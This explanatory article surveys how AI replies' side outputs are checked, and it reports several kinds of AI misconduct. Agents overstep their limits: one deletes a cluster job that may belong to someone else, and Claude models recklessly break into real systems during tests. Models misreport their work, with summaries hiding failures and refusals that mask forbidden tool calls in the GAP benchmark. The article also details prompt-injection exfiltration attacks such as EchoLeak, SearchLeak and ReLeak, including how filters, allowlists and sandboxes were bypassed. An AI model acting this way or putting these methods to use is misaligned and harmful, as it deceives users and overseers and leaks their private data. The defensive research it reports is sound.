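# Oversight of auxiliary AI outputs such as formatting, charts, summaries and tool calls

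## The parts of an AI reply and who checks them

AI systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini rarely return plain text alone. A reply can contain headings, links, images, tables and charts, and many products also let the model send email, edit files or query a database. Oversight of these outputs means inspecting or restricting them to prevent harm. Researchers have concentrated on the written part. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, observe that safety evaluations overwhelmingly measure whether a model refuses harmful requests in its text, although a model can refuse in words and still carry out the request through another output. Whether companies and users also check the text more closely than the other outputs depends on what each output can do and what safeguards limit it.

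### A sales report in six parts

Suppose a user asks an AI *agent* for a report on quarterly sales. An agent is a system that pursues a task over several steps by making *tool calls*, which are structured requests for a program to do something, such as query a database or send an email. The agent reads the company's sales files. Its reply contains a paragraph of findings, a table of figures, a chart, a link to an image such as the company logo, a tool call that emails the report to a colleague, and a closing summary of its work.

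The paragraph and the table are the *primary answer*, the output the user asked for and will presumably read or use. Everything else the system emits is *auxiliary output*. The chart could count as either, since some people would expect a sales report to have one. Each part takes effect through a *channel*, a route by which a model's output affects a person, a program or a network.

| Part | Who or what acts on it | Possible effect | Can anyone undo it? | Usual check before the effect |
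|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraph | The user | A false statement shapes a decision | Yes, until someone acts on it | The model's safety training, then the user's judgment |
| Table | Display software, then the user or a spreadsheet | Wrong figures spread to other documents | Usually, once someone spots the error | The user's review of the figures and any code behind them |
| Chart | Display software, then the user | A distorted picture misleads; in some products a click sends the model a new prompt | The picture, yes; a decision based on it, perhaps not | Limits on what the chart's code can reach; the user's own comparison with the data |
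| Image link | The user's browser, which requests the image | The address carries private data to a stranger's server | No | A rule that blocks outside images, or a check of the address |
| Tool call that emails the report | An email program | The report reaches the wrong person | Rarely, after delivery | The user's approval, an automated check, or nothing, depending on the settings |
| Closing summary | The user, who may read little else | The user believes that a step succeeded when it failed | Yes, if someone consults the full record in time | The user's judgment |

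Software processes most of these parts before the user sees them. A chat model typically writes in *Markdown*, a plain-text notation for headings, links and images, and a *renderer* turns that notation into what appears on the screen. For the table, the renderer only has to draw rows and columns. For an image link, the browser has to fetch the picture by sending the full address to a server. As OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains, websites commonly log those addresses, so an address containing private data can leak it even if the visible chat contains nothing sensitive.

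Companies therefore check the request before it is sent, but they use different checks. According to Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025), Gemini does not render images from outside addresses, and it replaces links that look unsafe with "suspicious link removed". ChatGPT fetches an address automatically only if that exact address already appears in an index of the public web, which a crawler compiles without access to anyone's conversations. For any other address, ChatGPT either tries a different site or shows the user a warning. The logo in the sales report would therefore not load in Gemini but might well load in ChatGPT.

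Charts also differ between products. Claude builds its charts in HTML, the web page language. According to Anthropic's *Custom visuals in chat and Cowork*, clicking inside a chart in ordinary chat sends the model a follow-up prompt, such as a request to look more closely at the third quarter. In Cowork, Anthropic's workspace for longer tasks, the same click sends nothing. ChatGPT makes some of its tables and charts by writing and running Python code. OpenAI's *Data analysis with ChatGPT* describes an environment where this code cannot make outside web requests. Users are responsible for checking the accuracy of the figures, and the article advises them to review the code, outputs and assumptions before relying on a result.

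Of the six parts, the email has the most obvious consequences, and how it is checked before sending depends almost entirely on the product and its settings. Copilot in Outlook can draft a message, but the user has to approve the text and press send (Microsoft, 2025). Claude can send a Gmail message itself. By default, it asks for approval before each one, according to Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors*. In Auto mode, a message can go out without approval unless an automated check flags it or the user's organization requires approval. Anthropic warns that the check "can miss risky actions". In an October 22 update to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic announced that Auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

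In the browser extension Claude for Chrome, users can choose a mode called Skip, in which "nothing checks its actions automatically", according to Anthropic. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes up to four permission levels that users may be able to choose from. At the strictest level, ChatGPT asks before it reads anything from a connected app. The loosest level, which OpenAI offers only for some individual apps or accounts, lets ChatGPT perform every supported action without further prompts. OpenAI gives sending an email as an example of an action that may need additional review.

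The closing summary changes no files and contacts no servers, but it can mislead a user who doesn't read the *transcript*, the full record of the session's messages, tool calls and results. If the summary gives the right recipient for the email but the transcript shows a different one, only someone who opens the transcript will find out.

### When a channel is lightly overseen

A channel is lightly overseen when its output has a real effect without first being adequately checked. An output is no cause for worry if it can't affect anything or if it is checked well beforehand.

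Security engineering has a similar test. In OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), Thomas Shadwell and Adrian Spânu write that an attacker needs a source, a way to influence the system, and a sink, a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. Their examples of sinks are sending information to a third party, following a link and using a tool, all of which appear in the sales report. They also set a goal for ChatGPT, close to the second condition, that dangerous actions and transmissions of sensitive data "should not happen silently or without appropriate safeguards".

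It is sometimes hard to tell whether an output has a real effect. Microsoft gives the example of a tool call whose content is harmless but which an outsider can see being made. A manipulated model can pass on one bit of information, a yes or a no, by making the call or not making it, and a check of the call's content alone would find nothing wrong. Other outputs look dangerous but can do very little. Code that draws a chart could in principle do many things, but inside ChatGPT's Python environment it cannot contact an outside server, so no one needs to inspect it for leaks, though the chart can still affect the reader.

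Where the effect is possible, a *monitor* has to inspect the output. A monitor is a person, a rule or a model that checks an AI system's outputs for harm. Monitors differ greatly in what they read and in what they can guarantee. Microsoft separates deterministic defenses, which guarantee that a particular attack will fail, from probabilistic ones, which make it less likely to succeed. Gemini's block on rendering outside images is deterministic. In another post, on its Workspace office programs, Google also counts user confirmation as deterministic, alongside cleaning links and limiting how an agent may chain tools together. That is a fair description of the software, which will always stop and ask, but it doesn't guarantee that the person will give the right answer.

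Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programming, used to ask for permission by default before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of such requests, but most are probably for routine commands, so the figure alone is weak evidence of how well people check them. In a more telling experiment by the company, a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 143 times (13.6%), while Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate for dangerous commands fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

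Anthropic published those numbers to justify a change to its own product, and developers with real data at risk might check more carefully than the testers, who were not working on their own projects. Even so, a drop to 5% is hard to reconcile with the idea that an approval button amounts to oversight. The automated check also missed problems in an earlier evaluation. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, by John Hughes, reports that it let through 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented to it. For instance, a request to "clean up" proposed code changes does not authorize the agent to overwrite the project's history. Whether that miss rate is adequate depends on which actions get through and whether anyone can reverse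 them.

Reversibility also explains why some outputs pass unchecked by design. Claude Code in Auto mode edits files inside the user's project without going through the automated check, because programmers normally keep those files under version control, which stores earlier versions and lets people review each change afterward. A sent email can't be undone this way. By a strict reading of the test, these file edits are lightly overseen, but a bad edit usually does little harm if someone reviews it before the code is used.

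### Three sources of harm

The emailed sales report could go wrong for different reasons. An outsider might have planted instructions in a file the agent read. The model might have made a mistake, or it might have had an aim that the user did not share.

*Prompt injection* is text planted in material a model reads, which the model then treats as instructions. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* calls it a form of social engineering in which a third party misleads the model. The text can sit in a web page, an email, a shared document or a tool result, and an attacker can hide it from human readers, for example as white letters on a white background. The purpose is often *exfiltration*, sending private data to someone who should not have it. Simon Willison, a programmer whose blog has dozens of posts on such attacks, says one common form uses images that leak data through their addresses.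 The planted text need not look like a command. OpenAI reproduces a 2025 email, first reported by outside researchers, that reads like an ordinary note about a company restructuring and asks for an employee's details to be sent to a supposed compliance system. In tests on ChatGPT with one particular user request, the attack worked half the time.

Anthropic divides the errors that agents make without an attacker's involvement into honest mistakes, where the agent misjudges what an action will affect, and overeager behavior, where it understands the goal but takes a step the user would not have approved. In one case from the company's internal log, a user typed "cancel my job". The agent searched the computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although the job could have belonged to someone else. An agent that emails a sales report to the wrong one of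 two similarly named mailing lists makes much the same mistake, and it is also overeager if nobody asked it to email the report.

The remaining possibility is a misaligned model, one that pursues a goal of its own. When Anthropic introduced auto mode, it wrote that it did not currently see this in practice. But in September 2026 the company assessed several incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It judged the behavior misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt at concealment. Recklessness in pursuit of an assigned task falls somewhere between overeager behavior and a separate goal, so the definitions do not cleanly separate error from misalignment.

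A check on the email itself does not need to identify the cause, because sending confidential figures to an outside address is wrong whoever or whatever prompted it. Anthropic's stated defense in every case is to block the action. Other checks work against only one cause. Software that scans incoming files for planted instructions will not catch a model that misreads a mailing list. Asking the agent to explain itself may reveal an honest mistake, but it is a poor safeguard if the model is following an attacker's instructions or hiding an aim, because the same model writes the explanation.

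### What counts as auxiliary

The email in the example is auxiliary only because the user asked for just a report. If the request had ended with "and send it to finance", sending the email would have been part of the job. The roles are almost completely reversed in a coding agent, where the user wants working software, the tool calls that edit files and run commands produce it, and the prose in between is commentary.

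Anthropic's automated check for Claude Code receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but the system removes the agent's prose and the results its tools return. Anthropic reasons that an agent could otherwise lead the check to a bad decision, for instance by asserting that the user had already approved a deletion. In tests, the check did worse on the set of overeager actions when the prose and tool results were included. With tool calls alone, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but also blocked actions that users had plainly asked for, because it no longer had their requests.

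In Claude Code, the text is the side output, and this check does not read it. The check will stop a command that deletes a shared database, but it cannot detect a closing message that describes a failed test as a success. Among tool calls, reading and searching files needs no review, and edits within the project skip the check, while shell commands, web requests and changes elsewhere on the computer go through it. In Gemini, a strict rule governs the image link, which is an auxiliary output, while checking the accuracy of the paragraph above it is left largely to the reader. The claim that side outputs escape scrutiny is therefore right about Claude Code's prose but wrong about Gemini's images, so it has to be tested for each product, and often for each setting.

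## Images, links and diagrams that send data when displayed

A browser fetches images while it draws a page, so displaying an AI system's reply can make the user's computer contact a server without anyone clicking.

### From text to network request

When the model writes the address of the company logo in the sales report, the address is only text, and no data has left the chat. The renderer then turns that text into an image element, the web page code that marks a space for a picture and gives its address, and the browser requests the picture from that address. The server receives the address even if it sends no picture back and the user sees a broken image.

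A web address names a server and a path on that server, and it may end with extra terms such as a search query. The browser sends all of this as written, so if the model puts the quarter's revenue in the path, the revenue ends up in the server's log.

A model can leak data without having network access itself. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) notes that Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office programs, could not send email by itself, so planted text telling it to email a secret would have achieved nothing. But it could write image addresses, and the browser sent the data when it requested the images. A reviewer checking the assistant's list of tools would have found no way for it to contact a stranger. Any other software that displays the reply can also make such a request, even a log viewer that a developer opens to look at a reply the product has blocked.

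Published reports of these leaks date back to 2023 and Bing Chat, Microsoft's chatbot at the time, which could read the web page a user had open. Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat*, a post on a security researcher's blog, describes how text in that page, such as a reader's comment or an advertisement, could take over the chatbot. In the demonstration, the planted text took over Bing Chat immediately and made it print a line announcing the takeover. Two turns later, Bing Chat displayed an image whose address contained an encoded summary of the page and the conversation, along with a secret from elsewhere on the page. The researcher added the delay to show how completely an attacker could control the chatbot.

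The researcher reported the flaw on April 8, 2023, and on June 15 Microsoft told him that it had a fix in place. His old tests no longer worked, and the page now came with a content security policy, which he said might be only part of the fix. In a later post, Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, he recalls that Microsoft was the first vendor to acknowledge and address the problem. Fixes for Claude, Gemini, GitHub Copilot, ChatGPT and many other products followed.

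### What a leak requires

An image address can leak private data only if the model has some to put in it. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) names three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. He says almost anything can provide the third, including loading an image or offering the user a link to click.

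These conditions apply to theft by an outsider. A model could also put private data into an image address by mistake, or for some purpose of its own, without any planted text. It would need only the data and a way to send it out. No known case is of this kind, but a defense that blocks the sending would cover such leaks too.

Willison lists fourteen products, from companies including OpenAI, Google, Amazon, Slack, Mistral, xAI and Anthropic, in which researchers had reported such attacks between April 2023 and February 2025. He adds three more from the weeks before he wrote. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the specific route through which data could be sent out.

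People want an office assistant to read their mail and files, and mail comes from strangers, so the first two conditions are part of the product. Embrace The Red argues that the outside channel is the only part a company can realistically enforce limits on, because prompt injection has no deterministic fix. Some filters try to recognize planted instructions, but an attacker can phrase the same instruction in endless ways and needs only one that gets through. Willison is deeply suspicious of products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, which he considers a failing grade in web security.

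### Content security policies

A *content security policy* is a web page's list of rules for where the browser may load content from. Each rule lists the approved domains for one kind of content, such as images, fonts or scripts. If a reply includes an image from a domain that isn't approved for images, the browser does not send the request, so no data reaches the stranger's server. The browser applies the rules whatever the model has written, so planted text cannot override them. After the 2023 fix, Bing Chat's policy still allowed images from a few trusted domains, and the four that Embrace The Red lists all belonged to Bing.

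The policy has two limitations. It restricts where a request can go but not what the address contains, so private data can still be sent to an approved domain. It also applies only to the browser's own requests, so it can't stop an approved server from contacting another server.

The lists also tend to grow. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) reproduces the image rule for Microsoft 365 Copilot, which by then had about thirty entries, including Bing, Teams, SharePoint and a LinkedIn media server. Several entries covered every subdomain of a site. Presumably each was there because some feature needed it. But an entry is safe only if nothing on that domain will forward a request to a third party, and it is hard to see how anyone could guarantee that for all of Teams or SharePoint.

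### EchoLeak and the approved domain

Ravia's team at Aim Labs developed EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot. It began with an email that looked like ordinary business correspondence, which the victim did not have to open. When the victim later asked Copilot a question about work, Copilot searched the mailbox for relevant material, found the email and followed the instructions in it. Researchers call this a *zero-click* attack because the victim does nothing with the attacker's message, although they still have to use the assistant.

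Microsoft had put several checks in the way, and the researchers got past each of them for a different reason.

A classifier screened incoming material for prompt injection. The researchers addressed the instructions in their email to the human recipient and never mentioned AI or Copilot, and the classifier let it through. Ravia concedes that such an email is inherently difficult to detect, since it reads like a request one employee might send another.

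Next, a filter removed outside links and images from Copilot's replies, but it had a more ordinary bug than the first. Markdown has more than one way to write a link, and the filter recognized only the common one. The renderer handled the others too, so links the filter missed still worked on the screen.

The remaining defense, the content security policy, at first blocked the image because the attacker's server was not on its list of approved domains. The researchers searched the approved domains for a service that would fetch an address on request. They found one in SharePoint, but it worked only if the victim accepted an invitation to an unfamiliar site. They then found one in Teams that required nothing from the victim. The browser sent its request to Teams, as the policy allowed, and Teams fetched the attacker's address, which contained the private data.

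The email also included a request that its recipient not mention it, for compliance reasons, and Copilot did not cite it as a source. According to Reddy and Gujral, the victim would have seen what looked like a broken link or image.

Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft deployed a full fix on its own servers in May, and the flaw became public on June 11. EchoLeak was a demonstration, and Microsoft said it had no evidence of real attacks. Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected.

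Sources disagree about how new the attack was. Ravia describes it as the first practical attack on an AI application that criminals could have used as a weapon, because earlier ones needed the user to point the chatbot at a malicious page or could extract only very limited data. Willison (2025), commenting on the post, calls it an extended variant of an attack already seen in a dozen products. Both descriptions seem fair, since the method of extracting data was old but a stranger could now use it just by sending an email.

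### Which defenses should have worked

Reddy and Gujral's case study includes a table that matches eight defenses to the steps of an attack like EchoLeak. Here are its entries in plainer terms.

| Defense | Steps it should block | Steps it should fail to block |
|---|---|---|
| Marking outside text as untrusted in the model's input | Outside text reaching private data; getting past the classifier | The leak without a click |
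| Using only internal sources by default | Outside text reaching private data; getting past the link filter | The leak without a click |
| Allowing only approved formats in replies | Outside text reaching private data; getting past the classifier and the link filter | Automatic image loading; the leak without a click |
| List of allowed or forbidden addresses | Getting past the link filter; the detour through an approved service; the leak without a click | Automatic image loading |
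| Strict content security policy | Automatic image loading; the detour; the leak without a click | None |
| Company server that fetches images only from signed, expiring addresses | Automatic image loading; the detour; the leak without a click | None |
| Human approval for outside content | Every step except the detour, where it does not apply | None |
| Monitoring outgoing traffic for private data and addresses | None | The leak without a click |

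The table is best read as the informed opinion of Reddy and Gujral. They state that they did not reproduce the attack or run any experiments, and they call the mapping theoretical in the caption, although the table looks like a set of test results and the text refers at one point to "our tests".

Some of the entries are debatable even on that reading. The table lists using only internal sources by default as a measure that would not have prevented the leak, but according to the text, EchoLeak "fails by design" if Copilot never uses email from unknown outside senders to answer questions about internal projects. The text is more convincing, because a model that never reads the email cannot follow instructions planted in it. The entry for human approval depends on people examining what they approve, and Anthropic's experiment with paid testers gives little reason to expect that they will.

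The entry for a strict content security policy needs the most care, because Copilot's content security policy failed. The entry is right only if the approved domains include no service that will fetch any address it receives, and nobody can tell that from reading the list of domains. Still, apart from human approval, the defenses expected to stop the final step all restrict where a request may go or who may make it, while those that work only on the text are expected to fail at that step. This matches how vendors have fixed these flaws.

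### SearchLeak and the streaming reply

A year after EchoLeak became public, the security company Varonis found that Copilot cleaned up dangerous content too late. Its report, *SearchLeak* (June 15, 2026), concerns the search feature of Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise. Microsoft's software was meant to wrap each reply before it could do any damage, so that the browser would show any web page code in it as text instead of running it.

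The trouble was that chat products *stream* their replies, displaying the words as the model produces them, while the wrapping applied only to the finished reply. The order of events was this:

1. Copilot began to stream a reply containing an image element, with private data in the image's address.
2. The browser displayed the unfinished reply, came to the image element and sent the request.
3. Copilot finished writing.
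4. The clean-up software wrapped the reply, and the image element turned into harmless text.

The data had already been sent by the fourth step. Anyone inspecting the reply afterwards would have seen the safe version, with the wrapping in place, and could reasonably have concluded that the check had worked.

The attack needed two other weaknesses. First, Copilot treated a search query in a link as instructions. The victim had to click the link, but it led to a genuine Microsoft site, so tools that judge links by domain had no reason to block it. Second, the researchers again used an approved service, this time Bing, to get the request past the content security policy. Bing has a feature that searches for pictures similar to one at a given address, and its servers fetch that picture to run the search. In the demonstration, the stolen data was the title of an email, which can be enough to reveal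 a login code.

Varonis argues that the attack would have failed if any one of the three weaknesses had been missing. That is probably true of this attack, and it may explain why no single team saw the danger. The Bing feature is useful and looks harmless to anyone thinking about image search. Bing's main domain had been an approved image source for Bing Chat since the 2023 fix, and Bing was on the Microsoft 365 Copilot list that Ravia published in 2025.

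Ratings of the flaw's severity differed. Varonis reports that Microsoft rated it critical, the highest level. But according to Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails, MFA Codes*, Microsoft's numerical score was 6.5, or medium, because the victim had to click a link, which looked legitimate. The US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5, or high, partly because it assumed that the victim didn't have to do anything.

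Microsoft has fixed the flaw. Varonis describes a demonstration by its own researchers and reports no real attacks. It mainly advises developers to clean a reply when it is displayed, and to treat any approved domain that fetches addresses for its users as a possible route for leaking data. The cleaning step is awkward to build because a filter on a streaming reply has to judge elements that are only half written. Developers can instead hold the reply back until the check has finished, but this loses the speed of streaming.

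### Fonts, and policies that change with the host

Images are not the only things a browser fetches for itself. In the autumn of 2025, the researcher behind Embrace The Red noticed that Microsoft 365 Copilot could display a small web page inside a chat. Microsoft had anticipated the obvious problem and removed image elements from these previews. But a web page can also request a background picture through its style settings, and the clean-up left that route open. (It was Copilot that found it, when the researcher asked for as many ways as possible to load something from outside.)

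The content security policy should have been a second barrier, but Word, Excel, SharePoint and Copilot's own chat page each applied a different list of approved domains. Some entries covered domains where outside customers could have their own pages, and others contained what looked like individual employees' usernames. Embrace The Red concludes that the policy was "not a reliable security boundary in Copilot".

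The rule for fonts was looser than the rule for images, so the researcher did not have to map all those lists. Copilot requested a font from his server, and the font's address contained the text of an email. The remaining safeguard was that the chat showed the small web page's code by default, and the browser loaded nothing until the user switched to the preview. The planted text contained an instruction to show the preview, and Copilot reliably followed it. In one demonstration, the user opened a shared Word document and typed only a greeting.

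He also combined the leak with Copilot's long-term memory, which stores facts about a user for later conversations. He planted an instruction in that memory to display such a preview whenever the user mentioned a password or a code. A single encounter with the malicious document could therefore leak information from conversations long afterwards. According to Microsoft's April 2026 documentation, changes to this memory left no entries in its audit log, so an administrator could not have found the cause there. Microsoft reported a fix for the memory attack in December 2025 and for the font and background routes on March 5, 2026, almost five months after the first report.

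This case shows a more serious weakness in content security policies than EchoLeak did. In EchoLeak, the policy worked as written, but its allowlist was too broad. Here the protection depended on which program the user had open, so a developer who tested Copilot in one program would have learned little about the protection in the others.

### Diagrams that become links

Many chat products can also draw diagrams from text, often using *Mermaid*, a notation in which a few lines of text describe the boxes and arrows of a flowchart. Mermaid diagrams can contain links, and in 2025 the researcher Adam Logue used such a diagram to get data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot.

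In Logue's demonstration, a user asked Copilot to summarize an Excel spreadsheet. According to Cyber Security News' *Copilot Prompt Injection Vulnerability*, white text hidden across several sheets made Copilot search for the user's recent emails instead. Copilot then encoded the emails and produced a Mermaid diagram that looked like a login button with a padlock. The button linked to an address containing the encoded emails, so a user who clicked it, thinking the document required a login, sent them to the attacker's server.

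This leak required a click, but that was a weak safeguard because the attacker had designed what the user was asked to click on. Getting a login button instead of the requested summary should make people suspicious, but office workers see login prompts all day. An earlier Mermaid flaw in Cursor, a program for writing code with AI, required no click because the diagram could load outside images by itself.

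Logue gave Microsoft the full report on August 15, 2025. Microsoft had trouble reproducing the attack at first, confirmed it on September 8 and fixed it by September 26. It removed all interactive links from Copilot's diagrams, and according to a summary of Logue's post on daily.dev, users can no longer interact with dynamic content in them. Of all the fixes described here, this seems the least likely to fail in some new way, because it doesn't depend on maintaining a list or judging addresses. It also took little away from users, since few can have relied on clickable flowcharts. Logue received no reward because Microsoft 365 Copilot was outside the scope of Microsoft's bounty program at the time.

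### Link previews in messaging apps

People increasingly talk to AI agents through messaging apps such as Slack and Telegram, whose display software the agent's developer does not control. When someone posts a link, these apps often show a preview with a title and a thumbnail, which requires the app to request the page. PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* points out that a click would produce the same type of request.

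When an agent writes a link containing private data, the data usually leaks in a browser chat only if the user clicks, but in a messaging app with link previews it leaks as soon as the message arrives. PromptArmor, a security company, found that OpenClaw, a popular agent, had this weakness when people used it through Telegram with the default settings. Its researchers set up a test site that recorded preview requests, and their example log included a name and an access key. The company expects many other pairings of agent and app to have the same weakness, and anyone can use the site to check a particular pairing.

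A content security policy doesn't prevent leaks through link previews. The policy applies to a chat web page, but the messaging company's own services fetch the previews. OpenClaw's users can turn off Telegram previews with one setting, and with previews off, the test site received nothing. PromptArmor wants messaging apps to offer this setting for individual chats and agent developers to use it. Until they do, neither the messaging company nor the agent's developer is clearly responsible. The messaging company designed previews for links that people had chosen to share, and the developer may not have thought of previews as part of what its product does.

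### Flaws disclosed since August 2026

Mascellino's *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant* (August 10, 2026) reported that a single crafted link could make Rovo, the assistant of the software company Atlassian, send out company data. Atlassian has fixed that flaw. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes a separate leak from Rovo that needed no click and worked despite an organization's restrictions on web search. PromptArmor's test server received work tickets and internal documents. On August 19, TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* covered CoSnitch, another set of Copilot flaws found by Varonis, which combined malicious links with planted memories and which Microsoft has also fixed.

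The most informative of the recent cases appeared on December 3. Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, announced three zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot by Cato AI Labs, the same team that had found EchoLeak under its earlier name. All three began as EchoLeak had, with an unread email that Copilot retrieved while answering an ordinary question. Microsoft's protections against prompt injection stopped none of them. They differed in how the data got out, as Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, explains:

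- Copilot put the data into an image address, the browser loaded the image, and Bing passed the request on to the attacker's server.
- Copilot saved a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file with a link that contained the data. Microsoft's own background software later processed the file and followed the link.
- Copilot ran Python code in an environment that was supposed to have no network access, and the code sent the data directly.

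The image attack is almost a repeat of SearchLeak. Cato reported the three flaws between July 29 and August 20, after Varonis had announced that SearchLeak was fixed. Microsoft had evidently closed one route through Bing but left at least one other open. It blocked the new route on November 15, about three months after the report.

In the second attack, the request went out when a program opened the file during routine work, even without a person viewing it or a browser rendering it. Checks that apply only to what appears in the chat window would have missed this. Microsoft fixed the flaw on November 11.

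AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) reports that the Python attack got past a block on outgoing traffic that Microsoft had documented. Microsoft rated this flaw critical, with a score of 8.6, and fixed it first, on September 17. OpenAI describes a similar restriction for the code that ChatGPT runs to make charts. Copilot's failure shows that a documented block still needs testing, though it isn't evidence that ChatGPT's restriction is faulty.

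Cato says it knows of no real attacks using any of the three methods, and Faisal reports that, according to Microsoft, no customers were affected. The same is true of EchoLeak. Researchers built all the cases above as demonstrations, and there is no public evidence that criminals used these flaws before the fixes.

How reassuring this is depends on who would have noticed an attack. A victim might have seen something odd on the screen, such as a broken image, an unrequested login button or a web page preview, but nothing to show that data had left. Microsoft may have had records on its own servers of requests that went through Teams or Bing, so its assurances about EchoLeak carry some weight. An AI company would have much less to search if the browser requested a font directly from a stranger's server, or if Telegram fetched a link preview. The flaws also stayed open after the companies learned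 of them: six weeks for the Mermaid diagram, about ten for Bing Chat and around four months for EchoLeak. Anyone who had found one independently could have used it throughout that time.

The companies in these cases did have checks on images and links. Copilot's replies went through more automatic checks for leaks than for accuracy, and Embrace The Red credits both Google and OpenAI with newer restrictions on web addresses that block some of the worst attacks, though small amounts of data can still get out. The checks failed because they didn't cover everything the software could do. A filter recognized only one of the several ways to write a link that the renderer accepted, or the clean-up ran only once the reply was finished, after the browser had begun to display it. Cato's researchers wrote of the period since EchoLeak that "too little progress has been made". Over the same period Copilot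 gained the ability to write files and run code, each of which created another way for data to leak.

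## Tool calls that contradict the written reply

The leaks through images and links needed only text from the model, but a tool call is an instruction from the model for a program to act. Developers train models to write refusals to harmful requests, such as a request for a stranger's medical records. A model that has learned to write "I can't help with that" might still open the records if it has a tool that can. In 2026, several groups of researchers tested whether models do this.

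### How the GAP benchmark scores a session

Cartagena and Teixeira gave six models an office job in one of six settings, including a drug trial, a school and a law firm. Each job came with four or five mock tools that returned invented records containing marked personal data. In most sessions, the researchers asked for something off limits, often using a trick such as posing as a senior official or inventing an emergency. They scored 17,420 sessions, including 3,887 in which they asked only for permitted information.

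Their software compared every tool call with a list of forbidden actions. A session was safe in deeds if the model attempted none of them, and an attempt counted even if the software blocked it. The software also searched the model's final message for refusal wording and for the marked data, and a session was safe in words if the message contained a refusal and no personal data. The *GAP* measure is the share of sessions that were safe in words but not in deeds, where the model attempted at least one forbidden call and then refused in its final message. A low score does not show that a model is safe, because a model that makes every forbidden call and never refuses scores zero.

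The researchers repeated every request under three versions of the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. In the neutral version, they told the model to use the available tools to help the user. In the safety version, they also told it to verify that an action was authorized before calling a tool, and to explain a refusal instead of going ahead. In the tool-encouraging version, they told it to call the relevant tools before responding. The table gives percentages of the sessions with forbidden requests, about 756 for each model and prompt.

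| Model | Forbidden call, neutral | Forbidden call, safety | Forbidden call, tool-encouraging | Refusal and forbidden call, neutral | Refusal and forbidden call, safety | Refusal and forbidden call, tool-encouraging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 | 5 | 26 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 69 | 27 | 84 | 21 | 7 | 28 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 67 | 43 | 76 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 79 | 62 | 50 | 4 | 7 | 1 |
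| Kimi K2.5 | 70 | 36 | 75 | 8 | 6 | 9 |
| GLM-4.7 | 77 | 40 | 85 | 7 | 4 | 8 |

In most of the failures the model did not contradict itself. It made the forbidden call and never refused, and usually it went on to show the personal data as well. The safety prompt reduced forbidden calls for all six models, so written instructions clearly do influence what a model does with its tools. But 219 contradictions remained under that prompt, and 108 of them came from the law firm, where talk of privilege and confidentiality readily sets off a written refusal. (DeepSeek's odd result has a dull cause that nobody has explained further: it used tools less when encouraged to use them more.)

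Claude's low figures come mainly from sessions in which it called no tool, 74% of them under the neutral prompt. In sessions with at least one call, all six models attempted something forbidden between 76% and 89% of the time. Cartagena and Teixeira conclude that Claude avoids tools and doesn't follow policy any better than the others. That seems too harsh, because calling no tool is usually the right response to a forbidden request, and a comparison limited to sessions with a call leaves out the sessions in which a model responded that way.

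### How much a refusal tells a reader

The starkest result came from GPT-5.2 under the tool-encouraging prompt, where the model had attempted a forbidden call in 211 (79%) of the 266 sessions that ended in a refusal.

The 79% applies only to sessions that ended in a refusal, and most did not. GPT-5.2 contradicted itself in 211 of the roughly 756 sessions in the condition, or about 28%, which is the figure in the table.

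GPT-5.2 attempted forbidden calls in 84% of sessions, or about 635. Subtracting the 211 that also contained a refusal leaves about 424 of the 490 sessions without one, or 87%. Forbidden calls were therefore only slightly less common when the model refused (79%) than when it didn't (87%). A refusal was very weak evidence that the model had not attempted a forbidden call, mostly because it attempted them in most sessions whatever it wrote.

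Claude's refusals were much more informative. Under the same prompt, only 7% of them came with a forbidden call, compared with roughly half of its other sessions (inferred from rounded figures). The other four models fell between these two. Someone who monitors an agent by reading its replies could therefore learn a good deal or almost nothing from a refusal, depending on the model.

### Looking first and declining afterward

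Some of these contradictions may have an innocent explanation. The tool-encouraging prompt required GPT-5.2 to call tools before responding, and the researchers scored the refusal only after all the calls ended. If the model opened a record, read it and then declined to pass on the contents, the session counted as a contradiction. In four of the six settings, any call to a tool that reached sensitive data was forbidden, whatever the model did with the data. In the other two, the software also checked which data the model requested.

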